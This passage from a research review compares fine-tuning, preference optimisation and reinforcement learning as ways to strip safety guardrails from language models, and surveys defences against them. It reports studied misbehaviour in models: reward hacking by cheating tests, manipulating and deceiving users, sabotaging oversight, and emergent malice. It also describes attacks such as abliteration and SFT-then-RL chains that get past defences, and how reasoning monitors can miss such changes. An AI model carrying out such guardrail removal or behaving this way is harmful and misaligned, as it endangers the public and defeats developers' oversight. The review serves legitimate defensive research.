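Chen and colleagues also ask why RL should forget less than SFT. SFT trains a model to cover everything in its target, while RL concentrates probability on whatever scores well, so RL might be expected to forget more. They show that the outcome depends on the shape of the starting distribution. If it has a single peak, learning something new means moving the whole peak, and RL loses slightly more of the old behaviour than SFT does (an overlap of 0.70 against 0.64). If it has two peaks, RL can move one and leave the other in place, while SFT draws probability away from the old peak to cover the new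 target. They argue that a language model is more like the second case because it has many separate skills.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the limit of that process in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. There, SFT on examples of only the new behaviour reaches its lowest training loss when the old behaviour has vanished. Real training runs stop long before that point, and a language model can usually select the appropriate behaviour based on the prompt, so the old behaviour is only partly forgotten.

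RL is known for causing less forgetting than other methods, and it is also very good at removing guardrails. Both are possible because RL preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't target. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. both count refusing harmful prompts among the existing abilities that training on a harmless task should preserve. Training with a reward for arithmetic mostly preserves refusals on other prompts. If the reward is instead for complying, training pushes only against refusals and preserves arithmetic.

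Where RL preserves a model's abilities, low KL divergence may not be the reason. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and traced which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) it used to answer them. The model trained with RL still used about 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after SFT, and it kept more of its earlier abilities. Yet its KL divergence from the original model was higher than the SFT model's. The RL run started from the SFT model, so RL must have brought some of the original heads back into use. This is one small model and one task, but it is a clear exception to the rule that forgetting increases with KL divergence.

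Another proposal was that RL does less damage because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL changed fewer weights because many of its updates were too small for a common 16-bit number format to record. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and the model performed just as well.

### A change at the start of the answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety-trained models differ from their counterparts without safety training mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. If the guardrail is concentrated in those tokens, each training objective should remove it differently.

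The SFT loss covers every token. In a 300-token answer, perhaps five tokens determine whether the model refuses, and the other 295 train it to imitate another writer's style and content. SFT should therefore remove refusals early, and most of the later training should be imitation, with any side effects that has. This fits the SFT runs described earlier in which harmfulness peaked and then fell, or the model deteriorated, as training went on.

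RL should have little to change after the opening of an answer, because a safety-trained model that has begun to comply already continues much as it would have without safety training. The low KL figures fit this, but an average can't show where in the answer the change occurred. Measuring the divergence token by token, as the study of shallow safety training did, would test this directly.

As in the toy model, DPO can remove much of its loss by making the refusal's opening words unlikely, which should leave a model that hesitates or evades.

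ORPO averages token log-probabilities over the length of each answer. The first five tokens make up a quarter of a 20-token refusal but less than 2% of a 300-token compliant answer, so ORPO's preference term should act mainly on the refusal. The model would then have to learn the compliant opening from the imitation term.

A guardrail can be shallow and still be hard to remove. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one refusing word, the guardrail is only one token deep, but RL will rarely sample anything else and SFT has to change the probabilities a lot. Depth therefore doesn't explain why Gemma 2 resisted LoRA so much better than the other models did.

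Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, and a safety-trained model may use it to consider whether it should help. Liu and colleagues report that this reasoning was empty after harmful SFT. After harmful RL, the model still reasoned its way to an answer but no longer raised ethical concerns. The SFT examples came from a Gemma chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the SFT models had probably learned to skip that step. These observations are qualitative, but they fit the distinction between SFT, which trains a model to copy another writer, and RL, which reweights the model's own answers.

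### Suppressing a refusal and supplying an answer

Zhang and colleagues examined Gemma 2 with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers and makes its prediction only from the last layer's output. The logit lens converts the output of earlier layers into words as if each were the last, which gives a rough view of what the model is about to write and at which layer that becomes clear.

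When given a harmful question, the original Gemma 2 showed apologetic words from about layer 27 of 42. The pattern was much the same after SFT with LoRA. After DPO, hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced the apologies. After ORPO, words relevant to the harmful request appeared from about layer 30. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for their view that DPO only suppresses a refusal, while ORPO also supplies an answer.

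The pattern is just what one would expect from the loss functions, but the discussion rests on a single question. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the logit lens results largely repeat the success rates. LoRA had mostly failed on Gemma 2, DPO had partly worked and ORPO had succeeded. The last layers produce the output, so a model that still refuses will show refusing words there, however it was trained.

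A stronger test would compare methods that worked equally well. On Llama 3.1, LoRA and ORPO had nearly the same success rate. If traces of refusal remained in the middle layers after LoRA but not after ORPO, that would be good evidence that the objectives remove guardrails differently. If the two looked alike, we could conclude from the contrast on Gemma 2 only that one method had worked and the other hadn't.

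### Harmfulness ratings and refusal directions after GRPO

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether GRPO changes how a model judges requests as well as how it responds to them. They had Gemma 3 12B rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on a single prompt. They calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave the ten digits, so that small shifts would show up. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of requests and rose for 3%, with similar shifts across categories of harm.

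The change in harm ratings is hard to explain if the guardrail is only a habit of starting answers with an apology. Rating a request doesn't require refusing it, so a change confined to refusal wording should not have affected the ratings. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that training altered a general notion of harmfulness inside the model. The model may also have recognised harm as well as before but become less likely to report it, since the reward favoured answers that treated a harmful request as acceptable. In either case, the model still rated these requests as fairly harmful, at 5.96, well above the middle of the scale, even though GRPO had trained it to answer such requests.

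In their other test, Russinovich and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a small set of directions associated with refusal, once in the original model and once in the retrained one. The average angle between the two sets was 29.2 degrees. Identical sets would be at 0 degrees, and unrelated ones, in a space with thousands of dimensions, at nearly 90. The two sets are therefore much closer to identical than to unrelated, though the team calls the change a significant rotation.

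They then removed these directions while the model was answering 42 harmful prompts that it normally refused:

| Intervention | Prompts refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 100% |
| Remove the original model's refusal directions | 12 | 28.6% |
| Remove the retrained model's refusal directions | 26 | 61.9% |
| Replace the original directions with the retrained ones | 20 | 47.6% |

The retrained model's directions still had some effect on refusal, since removing them stopped 16 of the 42 refusals. But removing the original directions stopped 30, and replacing them with the retrained ones restored only eight. GRPO seems to have preserved much of the mechanism for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but altered its link to refusal. Removing the same number of arbitrary directions would show how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

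Neither test included a model retrained with SFT or DPO, so the results describe only the mark that GRPO leaves, and the other objectives might well leave the same one. The two tests also used different models, so they can't show whether the lower ratings and the rotated directions occur together.

### Evidence from training that adds values

Two studies compare training objectives more systematically, but both examine what training adds to a model. Their results may not apply to guardrail removal, which starts from a model that already has guardrails.

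*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT set these positions, often very early in training, and the result depended on the data. A dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot made the models more neutral, while the synthetic Alpaca dataset tended to make them more supportive of the position in question. Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the models' positions very little. The chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style and expressed similar values, so the models could learn little about values from them.

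To test the objectives with a clear signal, the team built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained the same models on these pairs with PPO, DPO and SimPO. When the supportive answer was the preferred one, DPO raised the average probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would take a supportive stance on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO didn't change it. When the preferred answers went against the stance that SFT had established, DPO moved the model only partway towards the preferred stance.

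Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. In the few published comparisons of guardrail removal, the order is reversed, with PPO a strong method and DPO a weak one. An objective's strength therefore depends on the task. PPO's effect depends on how the reward compares with the penalty. DPO works best when it reinforces something the model already tends to do, and a safety-trained model seldom complies with harmful requests. DPO's partial effect on stances the model rarely took therefore looks like a closer parallel to guardrail removal than its 53-point gain does.

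*Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. It compared ordinary SFT, ORPO, and SFT on examples that include written reasoning about whether a request is safe. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to those from SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the examples therefore changed these directions more than adding ORPO's preference term did.

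SFT and ORPO still differed in their effects. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect on refusal after SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over many components. ORPO also left the models more resistant to attack. On a set of direct requests and jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Llama was 34.3% after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO, and for Gemma it was 31.0% and 0.0%. For Qwen the rates were much closer, at 7.4% and 3.8%.

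The training data were only partly matched, although the paper describes them as matched. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs preference pairs, so it used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset. Some of ORPO's advantage may therefore come from seeing more safety examples. SFT and ORPO produced similar refusal directions despite their different training sets, so that similarity is harder to attribute to the data.

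## Does guardrail removal change more than refusals?

A model that has lost its refusals can comply with harmful requests and still behave normally when nobody asks for harm. Models that produce harmful output without being asked have mostly come instead from training on flawed code, wrong advice or cheating at tests, with either SFT or RL. Retraining can also leave a model that complies with most requests but does poor work. A refusal test detects only the loss of refusals, which training on harmless data can also cause by accident.

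### Complying, volunteering harm and losing competence

Each outcome needs its own test. Harmful requests show whether a model complies when asked, and ordinary or open-ended questions show whether it produces harmful content without being asked. Tests of ability, accuracy and coherence show whether it has become less competent.

The best evidence that a model can comply with harmful requests without being malicious comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rewarded for answering every query and never trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it 44 questions that leave room for misbehaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow areas, such as its replies to vulnerable users, but it showed no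 general malice. The model is an imperfect parallel for guardrail removal because it never had refusal training to undo.

Lost competence can distort the other two measurements, because a judge may mark a garbled answer as harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each incoherent answer with a newly sampled one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, count an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Screening out incoherent answers still doesn't show why the rest are misaligned, since a model that has forgotten its safety training could give the same answer as one that has learned to be malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that misalignment after narrow training may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting.

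### How narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on one narrow kind of bad output. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code didn't, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The effect therefore depends on what the context implies about the answer as well as on the code itself.

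Wang and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who wanted money quickly. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than cartoonishly wrong advice. The ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned, so the ordinary version's guardrails did little to prevent misalignment from this kind of SFT.

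The OpenAI team explains the spread as a change of persona. They broke GPT-4o's internal activations into separate features and found one that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models less misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they could largely predict how malicious an answer would be from how close the question was to the training data in the original model's representation (the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73). They found no general misalignment direction that transferred between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives this view some support. Training on wrong advice raised OLMo 3 7B's share of misaligned answers from under 5% to over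 40%, and the rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data.

The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the task than on the field. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers for one task in one field, such as medical advice, and then tested them on other tasks and fields. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field.

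Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier usually avoided it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A rate measured with one model and one dataset therefore does not reliably predict the rate with others.

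### RL with a bad grader, and reward hacking

RL can cause emergent misalignment too. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice, and the model became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A grader gives only a score, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

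In these RL runs, unlike the SFT runs, the helpful-only model became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training, which would fit how GRPO depends on answers the model already writes. But the SFT runs used GPT-4o and the RL runs used o3-mini, so the results don't show which method causes more misalignment.

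In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found a similar buffer. They trained 11 chat models with GRPO on simulated users, half of whom gave higher ratings to answers that encouraged bad habits or flattered their views. In a therapy setting, two base models without safety training learned to exploit these users, while chat models of the same size hardly did. But the buffer wasn't reliable. Larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting but more harmful when they gave general advice or discussed politics.

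Eshuijs and colleagues argue that SFT bypasses this buffer, though their main experiments used only GRPO. The buffer probably offers little protection against deliberate guardrail removal either, because harmful RL rewards only compliance, whereas safe answers could also earn high ratings from their simulated users.

Misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, even when nobody rewards bad answers on purpose. For example, a model may learn to pass a program's tests without solving the problem. Anthropic researchers reported in late 2025 that models that learned to do this during RL became broadly misaligned.

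Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used GRPO to train the model on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. As with the insecure code, whether the misbehaviour spread depended on how the context framed it.

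Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report milder results: reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but not to broad misalignment. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Jose and Stastny placed the model in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague, which give it more opportunity to misbehave than a short question does.

They also found that a model's stated views poorly predict how it will generalise. Before RL, they trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models endorsed that view, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

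### Is there a comparison on matched data?

No published study appears to compare SFT, preference optimisation and RL on matched data for emergent misalignment. The closest is an experiment by Askin and colleagues, who first made a teacher model misaligned and then had copies of the original model learn from it on harmless prompts. They compared three ways of learning:

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the teacher supplies | Misalignment passed on |
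|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Text | Least |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Probabilities for every possible next token | More |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for the tokens the student chose | About as much as off-policy distillation |

Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't protect it if whatever scores those answers is misaligned. Like RL, on-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers, but the teacher scores every token, whereas an RL grader usually scores only the whole answer. The experiment didn't include a preference optimisation method.

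*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found some benefit from on-policy data. It used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on bad answers under an instruction that explained them away. Repeating the instruction during testing brought the misalignment back in about 12% of answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 22% when another model had written them. In both cases, an evaluation without the instruction could have missed the problem.

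There is even less evidence for preference methods. Eshuijs and colleagues describe earlier work by Williams and colleagues, who used KTO to train models on simulated user feedback. The models became manipulative and deceptive, and learned to target the users who rewarded this. This shows that a preference method can produce behaviour well beyond compliance, but not how its effects compare with those of SFT or RL.

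### Equal refusal rates, different abilities

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared two ways of removing guardrails from six Llama and Qwen models, three of them reasoning models. One was jailbreak-tuning, the form of SFT that did slightly more harm than the others in TamperBench. The other was weight orthogonalisation, a form of abliteration that edits the weights. These are averages over the six models, recalculated from the published results, in per cent:

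| Measure | Before | Jailbreak-tuning | Weight orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 74 | 31 | 32 |
| Wrong answers on common misconceptions | 53 | 62 | 56 |
| Summaries with factual errors | 34 | 76 | 33 |
| Score for following instructions | 66 | 36 | 67 |
| Success at jailbreaking other models | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Cyberattack requests assisted | 82 | 87 | 92 |

Jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalisation removed about the same share of refusals, so they would look equally dangerous on a refusal test. But after jailbreak-tuning, most of the models' summaries contained factual errors, and on average the models were slightly worse at attacking other models than before. Weight orthogonalisation left ordinary abilities almost intact and made the models more useful to an attacker. Halloran concludes that it is the more dangerous method.

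That conclusion is sound for the models in the study, but the results are weaker evidence about SFT in general. Most of the jailbreak-tuning data was unrelated to harmful requests, and every model was trained with the same settings. Some of the damage may come from that unrelated text or from poor settings, and training on the harmless part of the data alone would help show how much. Other SFT runs have removed guardrails with little loss of ability, while some of the abliterated models in Microsoft's study were badly degraded. The jailbreak-tuning study also leaves out RL and preference optimisation.

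### Disclaimers and reasoning text

The objectives also change a model's writing in different ways. In the examples that Liu and colleagues examined, harmful SFT often left disclaimers but no written reasoning, harmful RL often left written reasoning but no disclaimers, and the DPO model tended to repeat the request. These differences affect how easily a defender would notice the change. A search for refusal phrases would probably count the DPO model's repetition as a successful attack, even though it provides no help with the request. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble may have nothing to read after harmful SFT. After harmful RL, the reasoning treats the request as routine, so the monitor would have to recognise that the subject is harmful.

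RL with a grader that rewards wrong advice can leave a more obvious sign in the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that after such training, o3-mini sometimes adopted another persona as it reasoned, such as a "bad boy". It did so on many more prompts than after training that rewarded correct advice.

### Losing safety by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with everyday instructions, and *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that SFT on school and competition mathematics made all four tested models steadily more harmful as training went on.

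Training a guardrail with DPO doesn't seem to make it harder to remove than training it with SFT. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 base model with DPO until it answered none of the harmful test requests. SFT on 100 everyday examples then raised the attack success rate to 67%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only one percentage point more. Models that had learned to refuse through SFT lost their guardrails in a similar way.

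RL on harmless tasks appears to damage guardrails less than SFT does. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 25 points after SFT and fell by 3 points after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They conclude that this kind of RL preserves guardrails.

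Recalculating the results model by model shows that the 3-point fall is misleading, because it comes entirely from two runs on a mathematics model. That model gave harmful answers to about 60% of the requests before training, so its guardrails were already weak. In the other four RL runs, the share rose by roughly 1 to 4 points.

The fairest comparison is on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers 10% of the time before training, 14% after RL, and 25% and 44% after SFT in two versions. RL raised the rate, but by much less than SFT did. The SFT versions were trained on different data, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

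Yong and Bach (2025) report less reassuring results for RL in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code often complied with harmful requests after justifying it in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that the user was a security tester. This happened after SFT, RL or both. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions.

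Yong and Bach's scoring method partly explains why their results differ from those of Cho and colleagues. Yong and Bach counted any answer graded 2 or more on a scale from 1 to 5 as harmful, while the classifier behind the lower figures is designed to detect unambiguous harm. The models could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked.

The methods rank differently on other kinds of harm. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. Under neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 18% for the chat models, 42% after SFT and 31% after RL, but stereotyped answers rose most after RL. The SFT models also refused 83% of simple ethics questions, up from under 1%, so a model can refuse more often and still be less safe. Each method was tested on a different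 set of models, so the differences between methods partly reflect the choice of models.

Two studies from October 2026 examine which harmless training data weakens a model's guardrails. One of them, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), shows that training a model to stop refusing harmless requests can also make it comply with harmful ones.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, searched Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset with 939,343 entries, for examples that make models less safe. They estimated each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients of unsafe answers. Removing the closest-matching fifth of the dataset lowered the success rate of a standard jailbreak by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. This also worked better than asking a language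 model to pick out the unsafe examples, which fits the idea that the damaging data doesn't look harmful.

The same technique links accidental safety loss to emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of code examples with those of malicious answers in two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The malicious answers were the models' own. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was the closer match 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model, against 50% by chance. Insecure code and malicious advice can push a model's weights in similar directions even though they have almost nothing in common as text.

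## Do defences and repair work equally well against each method?

Most published defences assume the attacker uses SFT, and harmful RL has got past nearly all of those tested against it. TokenBuncher, a defence built against RL, held up very well in its creators' tests but needs help against SFT. Repair is harder to compare. DPO restored safety well in one study and RL with a reversed reward failed badly in another, but the studies differ in so many ways that the training method may not be why the results differ.

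### Defences that rehearse an SFT attack

The usual way to protect an open-weight model is to simulate the attack before release. The developer trains the model on harmful answers for a few steps, observes how its refusals weaken, and then adjusts the model so that the same steps would weaken them less. Booster, one such defence, reduces the effect of simulated harmful updates. CTRAP and SEAM make training that undoes the refusals also ruin the model's general ability. T-Vaccine disturbs the layers that matter most for safety while the model is learning to refuse, so that the refusals survive later disturbance. RepNoise instead tries to erase information about harmful answers from the model's internal representations.

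All of these defences prepare the model for an attacker who supplies harmful text, but an RL attacker instead reinforces whatever compliant answers the model writes itself. A defence can therefore make one collection of harmful answers very hard to learn without affecting the answers that RL would reinforce. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a defender can simulate SFT because it follows a stable path towards fixed answers, while an RL run is much less predictable. Distance may matter too, because harmful RL moved models only about a sixth as far as harmful SFT by KL divergence, and so might never reach a trap that lies further along the SFT path. None of these studies traced where the traps lie, so this last explanation is a guess.

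Rosati and colleagues, who did the early PPO and DPO experiments, were the first to report the problem, in their 2024 paper *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult*. Liu and colleagues cite them for the finding that defences that work against SFT often fail against RL. Feng and colleagues cite them for the finding that RL can readily bypass existing defences.

### Five defences under RL attack

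In a larger follow-up test, Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster, SEAM and their own TokenBuncher to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and attacked every model with four RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models, recalculated from the published results. The post-attack columns are also averaged over the four algorithms.

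| Defence | Unsafe answers after RL, HarmBench | Unsafe answers after RL, StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil after RL | School mathematics before attack | Harmless requests answered before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 81.1 | 95.3 |
| RepNoise | 48.7 | 74.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 46.4 |
| CTRAP | 37.9 | 72.9 | 41.3 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| Booster | 39.6 | 65.9 | 29.7 | 62.3 | 72.7 |
| SEAM | 42.0 | 71.2 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 44.4 |
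| TokenBuncher | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 80.8 | 92.7 |

The paper's headline figures are reductions in harmful score of 52.4% for TokenBuncher, 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP. The results in its table imply a wider gap, with average reductions of about 62 percentage points for TokenBuncher, 1 for RepNoise and 7.5 for CTRAP.

All four older defences also lowered the models' school mathematics scores by at least 17 points, and the models with RepNoise or SEAM refused more than half of a set of harmless requests. The defences would still have looked good in an ordinary safety test. Before the attack, the models with CTRAP or Booster gave unsafe answers to less than 3% of HarmBench, compared with 8% to 22% for the undefended models, but the protection was gone within 50 RL updates.

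The comparison is less damning for the older defences than it looks. Feng and colleagues ran them with default settings, but a defence, like an attack, may need tuning for each model. The table also covers only RL attacks, so it doesn't show how much better these defences would have done against SFT. Each specially defended model in TamperBench was also broken by at least one of the benchmark's attacks, most of which use SFT, so some of the older defences' apparent weakness against RL may not be specific to RL.

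### The same defence against SFT and RL

For a direct comparison, one has to go to Liu and colleagues, who tested two defences against both methods on Llama-3-8B.

T-Vaccine worked better against SFT than against RL. With the 64 harmful prompts from the main experiments, it lowered the attack success rate by 14.7 points for SFT and 6.7 points for RL. If those reductions are measured from the main results, about 70% of attacks still succeeded after SFT and 90% after RL, so T-Vaccine is not a reliable defence against either. With a mix of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, T-Vaccine lowered SFT's success rate by 6.0 points, while RL's rose by 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing in safe data makes harmful RL stronger, but a rise of 0.8 points is only about seven answers out of 820.

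SafeLoRA acts after training. It looks at how the weights have changed and projects the changes back into a region that it treats as safe. Liu and colleagues tried two versions and measured mean harmfulness on the scale from 1 to 5:

| | No defence | SafeLoRA, milder version | SafeLoRA, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 4.81 | 4.49 | 3.12 |
| After RL | 4.96 | 4.68 | 3.33 |

They describe RL as the more robust attack because its scores fell less in both versions, though the differences are only 0.04 and 0.06 of a point. SafeLoRA worked about equally well against the two methods, as one would expect of a defence that examines only the finished weights. The repair was partial, since it did not restore the original model's score of 1.15. SafeLoRA is also no use for open-weight models, because an attacker won't run it.

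### How TokenBuncher works

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. TokenBuncher exploits this by training the model, before release, to respond to harmful requests in nearly the same way every time. Feng and colleagues measure the variety of a model's responses by their entropy. At each token, it is

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

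The obvious defence is to minimise entropy directly, as a loss, on a collection of harmful requests. The team tried this first, and it helped somewhat. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers after an RL attack from 78.6% to 42.5% on StrongREJECT, but only from 45.0% to 40.5% on HarmBench. The model had become predictable on the defender's requests, but it still occasionally answered other requests differently, and the attack reinforced those answers.

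TokenBuncher therefore uses RL for the defence as well. The model writes several answers to each harmful request, and the reward for each answer is minus its average entropy. Training on the model's own answers covers some of the rare ones that a fixed dataset would miss. For ordinary requests, the reward is minus the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages change. The defender needs harmful requests (10,000 in these experiments) and some ordinary ones (800), but no written answers. Because the reward for harmful requests doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, training makes the model more likely to do whatever it already does most often. The method therefore suits a model that mostly refuses and would be a poor choice for one that mostly complies.

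Low entropy alone leaves a weakness. The refusing token gets nearly all the probability, but the other tokens keep their old order, with those that begin a harmful answer ranked above nonsense. If an attack shifts even a little probability away from the refusal, the harmful tokens are the next most likely. TokenBuncher scrambles that order in a separate training step, where the target gives the refusing token 99% of the probability and spreads the last 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that then pushes probability away from the refusal pushes much of it into random tokens, and the model starts to write gibberish. Training starts with a phase devoted to entropy, then alternates between lowering entropy and scrambling the order.

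The scrambling seems to work as intended. The three undefended models averaged 15% on WMDP-evil, the test of harmful specialist knowledge, before an attack and 54% after it. The defended models averaged 8% after an attack, below the undefended models' starting score.

### A ceiling on the gradient

Feng and colleagues support the method with a bound on how hard RL can push:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

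$J$ is the average reward the attacker is trying to raise, the left-hand side is the size of its gradient, $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's answers, and $C$ is a constant. The gradient must approach zero as the entropy does, whatever the grader rewards.

The bound on the gradient falls slowly because it scales with the square root of the entropy. The toy model, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.36. If refusal rises to 0.999 and the other two keep their ratio, the entropy drops to 0.008, about a forty-third, but the bound drops only to about a seventh. The bound also limits the gradient, not the change in the weights. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so a weak but consistent signal can still produce sizeable updates. The attacks in these tests failed even though they used such an optimiser, which is better evidence for the defence than the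 bound is.

The formula uses entropy on the attacker's requests, but the defender can lower entropy only on the requests it has. When the attack used requests of a very different kind, 13.5% of the defended Qwen2.5-7B's answers on HarmBench were unsafe, compared with about 1% in the standard test. That is still far below the undefended model's 45%. Adding a tenth of the new requests to the defender's data and training a little longer reduced the defended model's unsafe rate to 0.5%. A developer with broad data can protect against many kinds of requests this way, but it has to guess in advance which ones an attacker will use.

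The evidence for the defence's premise is somewhat mixed. Feng and colleagues observed that entropy fell steadily as RL taught a Qwen model school mathematics, and concluded that RL works by using up entropy. Liu and colleagues measured a rise in entropy during harmful RL. The defence could still work despite this disagreement, because it requires only the weaker claim that RL can't get started without some variety.

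Making the attack five times as long didn't weaken the defence. Customers could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes, and unsafe answers stayed below 1% when an RL attack followed SFT on number puzzles, RL on mathematics or DPO on a standard preference set. But the inventors ran these tests themselves, and they caution that the method isn't a complete solution and that better attacks may come. They also call it the first effective defence against harmful RL, though Liu and colleagues cite an earlier attempt, a 2025 study by Cao that tested a defence against GRPO in two areas of harm.

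### Why TokenBuncher needs a partner

Low entropy does not slow SFT. In the toy model, TokenBuncher raises the gap that drives the SFT update from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the update would be slightly larger. The bound applies only to training on the model's own answers.

An attacker could therefore use some SFT to weaken the model's refusals and then continue with RL. Feng and colleagues report that, even with TokenBuncher alone, the model lost basic abilities as this attack made it more harmful. For stronger protection, they trained the protected model further with SEAM's self-destructive loss. Even a very small amount of harmful SFT then degraded the model badly, and an attacker could match the harmfulness that RL produces in an undefended model only by accepting a severe loss of ability.

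The two kinds of defence are therefore compatible, but the defence against SFT remains the weaker one. An attacker can still get a model that sounds harmful, though a less capable one. SEAM also caused the largest loss of any defence in the table above, lowering average accuracy in school mathematics from 81% to 48% before any attack. Before combining the two, a developer would want to know how much of that loss would remain in the combined defence.

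### Testing a customer's grader

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can filter the data that customers upload for SFT and preference optimisation, but Gong and colleagues found that well-known safety filters have limited accuracy and that the harmful examples they miss can still undermine a model. An RL job includes no answers to filter, and the grader may run on the customer's own computers, where the provider can't read it.

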